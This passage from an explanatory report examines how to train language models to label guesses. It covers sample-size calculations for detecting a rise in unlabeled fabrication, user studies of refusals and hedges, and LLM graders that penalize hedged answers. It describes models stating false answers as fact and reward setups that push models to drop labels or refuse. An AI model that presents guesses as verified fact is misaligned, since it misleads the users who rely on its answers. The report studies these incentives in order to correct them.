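A rise from 10% to 12% is small enough for chance to hide. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions each arm must answer is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

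The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 10% and 12%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

| Rise in the unlabeled fabrication rate | Questions per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | about 700 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |

A test with a few hundred questions, or a large test divided into small groups, could therefore miss a substantial increase. With 3,800 questions split evenly among five subject areas, each area has 760, which is enough to detect a rise to about 15% but not to 12%.

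The formula assumes that the arms answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the researcher can compare them question by question and may need fewer questions. For example, if only one arm gives an unlabeled falsehood on 8% of the questions, about 1,600 questions would be enough to detect the 2-point rise. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, so planning for 3,800 questions is safer.

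Failing to detect a rise in unlabeled guessing doesn't establish that there was none. To support the claim that comply-and-label training is safe in this respect, researchers should state in advance how large a rise would matter, then check that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between arms excludes a rise that large. If the true rate of unlabeled guessing is 10% in both arms, about 3,500 questions per arm give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points.

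Two training runs with the same data can produce models that behave differently, and testing the models on more questions doesn't correct for this. For this reason, Wichers and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least five runs. If the unlabeled fabrication rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 2-point gap between two single runs would be fairly weak evidence. Five runs per arm would reduce the standard error of the difference from about 1.4 points to 0.6.

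## How people and automated graders judge labeled guesses

A model that passes every test for unlabeled fabrication could still be of little use if people ignore its labels or would be better off with a refusal. None of the experiments below directly tests labeled guesses against refusals, but together they give some idea of how the two would compare.

### Satisfaction with refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 US adults each rated 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. Nearly three quarters of them used AI tools at least a few times a week. The responses, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, included correct answers and false answers stated as fact, but no labeled guesses. One group saw no refusals. Each of the other four saw either two or four, with or without a short reason such as a lack of relevant information.

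| Response | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 |
| False answer stated as fact | 3.0 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |
| Refusal with a reason, two in 18 responses | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, four in 18 responses | 1.4 |

Participants noticed some of the errors, rating the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1. They were still much more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. This may reflect momentary disappointment more than a settled preference, because when participants were later asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, their average reply was 3.0, about the middle of the scale.

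The refusals had no clear effect on trust. The study measured trust only as part of an overall rating that also covered warmth, competence, usefulness and intention to use the system again, and this rating didn't differ significantly between the five groups. Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. The study didn't track what people did afterward.

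These ratings would make a bad training reward. Guesses would average at least 3.0 even if they were always wrong, so a model would never get a higher average reward by refusing. The ratings might also discourage labels, because participants tended to be more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident.

### Whether a hedge improves decisions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured whether people end up with the right answer and how often they accept an error despite a warning, which satisfaction doesn't show. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick search. Three groups saw answers from an AI system, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."),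 and in the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI system. All four groups could search the web.

People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The table separates the results by whether the system was right.

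| What participants saw | Participants correct when the system was right | Participants correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers from the system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answers with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Answers with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge, compared with 67% of those without one. That is a clear improvement, but it is still a lot of errors to accept after a warning. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since people without the system got 35% of the same questions wrong.

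Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still helped, seemingly because they led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A label that appeared mainly on doubtful answers should help more.

The group without an AI system is the nearest thing to a group that received refusals. Compared with having no system, a first-person hedged answer raised accuracy by 11.3 points when the system was right and lowered it by 12.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for a system with a different error rate, a hedged answer would beat no answer when its chance of being right exceeded

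12.7 / (11.3 + 12.7) ≈ 53%

The same calculation gives 75% for the system that never hedged, so the hedge would make many more guesses worth giving. But it gives 76% for the impersonal hedge, which suggests that the exact wording matters, the estimates are noisy, or probably both.

This comparison may make refusals look better than they are, because people without the system reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, while someone whose chatbot has just refused may give up. Searching the web also wouldn't help with the lost email.

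Participants made better decisions when the system used first-person hedges, but their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness didn't change significantly. One participant called it "very non-committal".

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a much stronger response to wording on trivia questions. People relied on an answer 84% of the time when it was introduced by "I am sure it's", 16% for "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Even so, the difference from the medical experiment is large, since participants there agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. Those answers continued with an explanation and links, which may have given people reasons to accept them. A reconstruction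 is also long and detailed, so a hedge at the top may affect readers less than the trivia results suggest.

### A sentence, a number or a tag

A newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), compared other ways of displaying uncertainty, using similar medical questions and many of the same measures. Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The fourth saw each word shaded red according to how unlikely the model had been to choose it.

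| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accepted its wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words, which should act as a warning, instead increased overall agreement with the AI. Scores for each step made people check less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions with scores, compared with 55.7% without. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page, but it didn't make their judgments more accurate.

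No group saw a hedge in words, so this isn't a failed replication of the earlier result. The displays also had less room to help, because people who saw no uncertainty information accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the earlier experiment. The scores may also have been misleading, since language models are often overconfident when wrong, and a low uncertainty score beside a wrong answer can reassure the reader.

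For a single fact, labeling a guess with a first-person sentence at the start has the best support. A confidence number for the whole answer has little support here because it didn't reduce agreement and made people only slightly less confident in their own answers.

Neither design shows the user which parts of the lost email to doubt, so a reconstruction needs tags on individual details. The results for shaded words are a reason for caution, but they may not apply to these tags. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would do, and it may give a high probability to an invented detail that fits the story. A tag on the burst pipe would mean that the pipe isn't in the notes. Shading may also have made the unshaded words look verified, which would be harmful if the model were wrong about them. If the tags are accurate, untagged details such as the deposit and the venue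 deserve the extra trust.

A trainer could combine the designs by starting the reply with "I guessed the burst pipe and the offer to phone on Monday" and tagging both guesses in the draft. It would be worth testing first whether users can later tell which details in the draft came from their notes.

### When every answer carries a label

People may stop paying attention to labels that appear on every answer, and even a reader who still notices them can't use them to decide which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the reader has time to check 30. If the model labels 30 answers and 15 of those are wrong, checking the labeled answers finds 15 errors. If it labels all 100, checking 30 at random would find about six.

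Loss of attention would make this worse, but neither medical experiment could measure it, because each participant answered only eight questions in a single session. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though major chatbots always display warnings, but they didn't test whether familiarity is the cause.

In the refusal study, giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when people saw two refusals, but by only 0.18 points, which could be chance, when they saw four. The reasons may have become less persuasive with repetition, or people may have been annoyed at being refused more often. The result concerns satisfaction, so it can't show whether people read the reasons less carefully.

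A proper test of whether people start to ignore labels they see often would run for several weeks, with labels on a different share of answers for each group, for example 10%, 50% and 100%. The researcher would include some labeled errors and compare how often people checked them in the first and last weeks. If checking fell most in the group that saw labels on every answer, a trainer would have a reason to penalize needless labels more heavily.

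### Graders that penalize hedging

Training usually relies on language models to grade responses, and some of these graders treat a hedge as a mistake. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures this. The researchers took 2,000 answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts. The graders were given a reference answer for each response. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

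| Grader | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of the hedged answers. In a smaller test, hedging had almost no effect on human graders, who agreed with the original verdicts on 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. People can apparently ignore a hedge when they have a reference answer and a clear instruction to check correctness, whatever they might feel about it as users.

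The bias was also strong when a grader chose between two responses, as in preference training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%. Training on such preferences would teach a model to drop its labels. All of these graders date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but a trainer should still test for the bias.

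A biased grader can cancel a reward designed to encourage labels. In the earlier scoring variant, a right answer earns 1 point, or 0.5 if labeled, and a wrong answer loses 4 points, or 1 if labeled. With a perfect grader, labeling is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 67% and 86%.

Now suppose the grader makes errors as often as GPT-4o did on GPT-4's answers. It accepts 92.7% of right answers and 17.9% of wrong ones when they are plain, but only 73.7% and 11.4% when they are hedged. If the model's guess has a 70% chance of being right, the grader accepts the labeled version with probability

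0.7 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 0.114 ≈ 0.55

The average reward is then 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 1, or about −0.17, instead of the intended 0.05.

| Chance of being right | Refusal | Labeled guess, perfect grader | Labeled guess, biased grader | Plain answer, biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

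With this grader, a labeled guess is never the best choice. The model scores best by refusing when its confidence is below about 83% and answering plainly above that, so training would bring back the refusals it was meant to remove. If the grader judged labeled answers as accurately as plain ones, labeling would still be the best choice between about 65% and 91% confidence, so ordinary grading mistakes don't explain the problem.

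Instructions alone may not fix this, since the EMBER researchers tried several grading prompts and none fully removed the bias. A safer approach is to grade the content and the label separately. A program would remove the label so that one grader could check the remaining answer without penalizing the hedge. Another grader would check whether the label was specific and correctly placed, and the trainer would combine the two verdicts using the scoring rule.

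The trainer can check that the content and label grades are separate by giving the graders the same answers with and without labels, as EMBER does. Only the label grade should change. For reconstructions, the check should include drafts with many tags, because removing ten tags from an email is more likely to leave awkward text that a grader might mark down.
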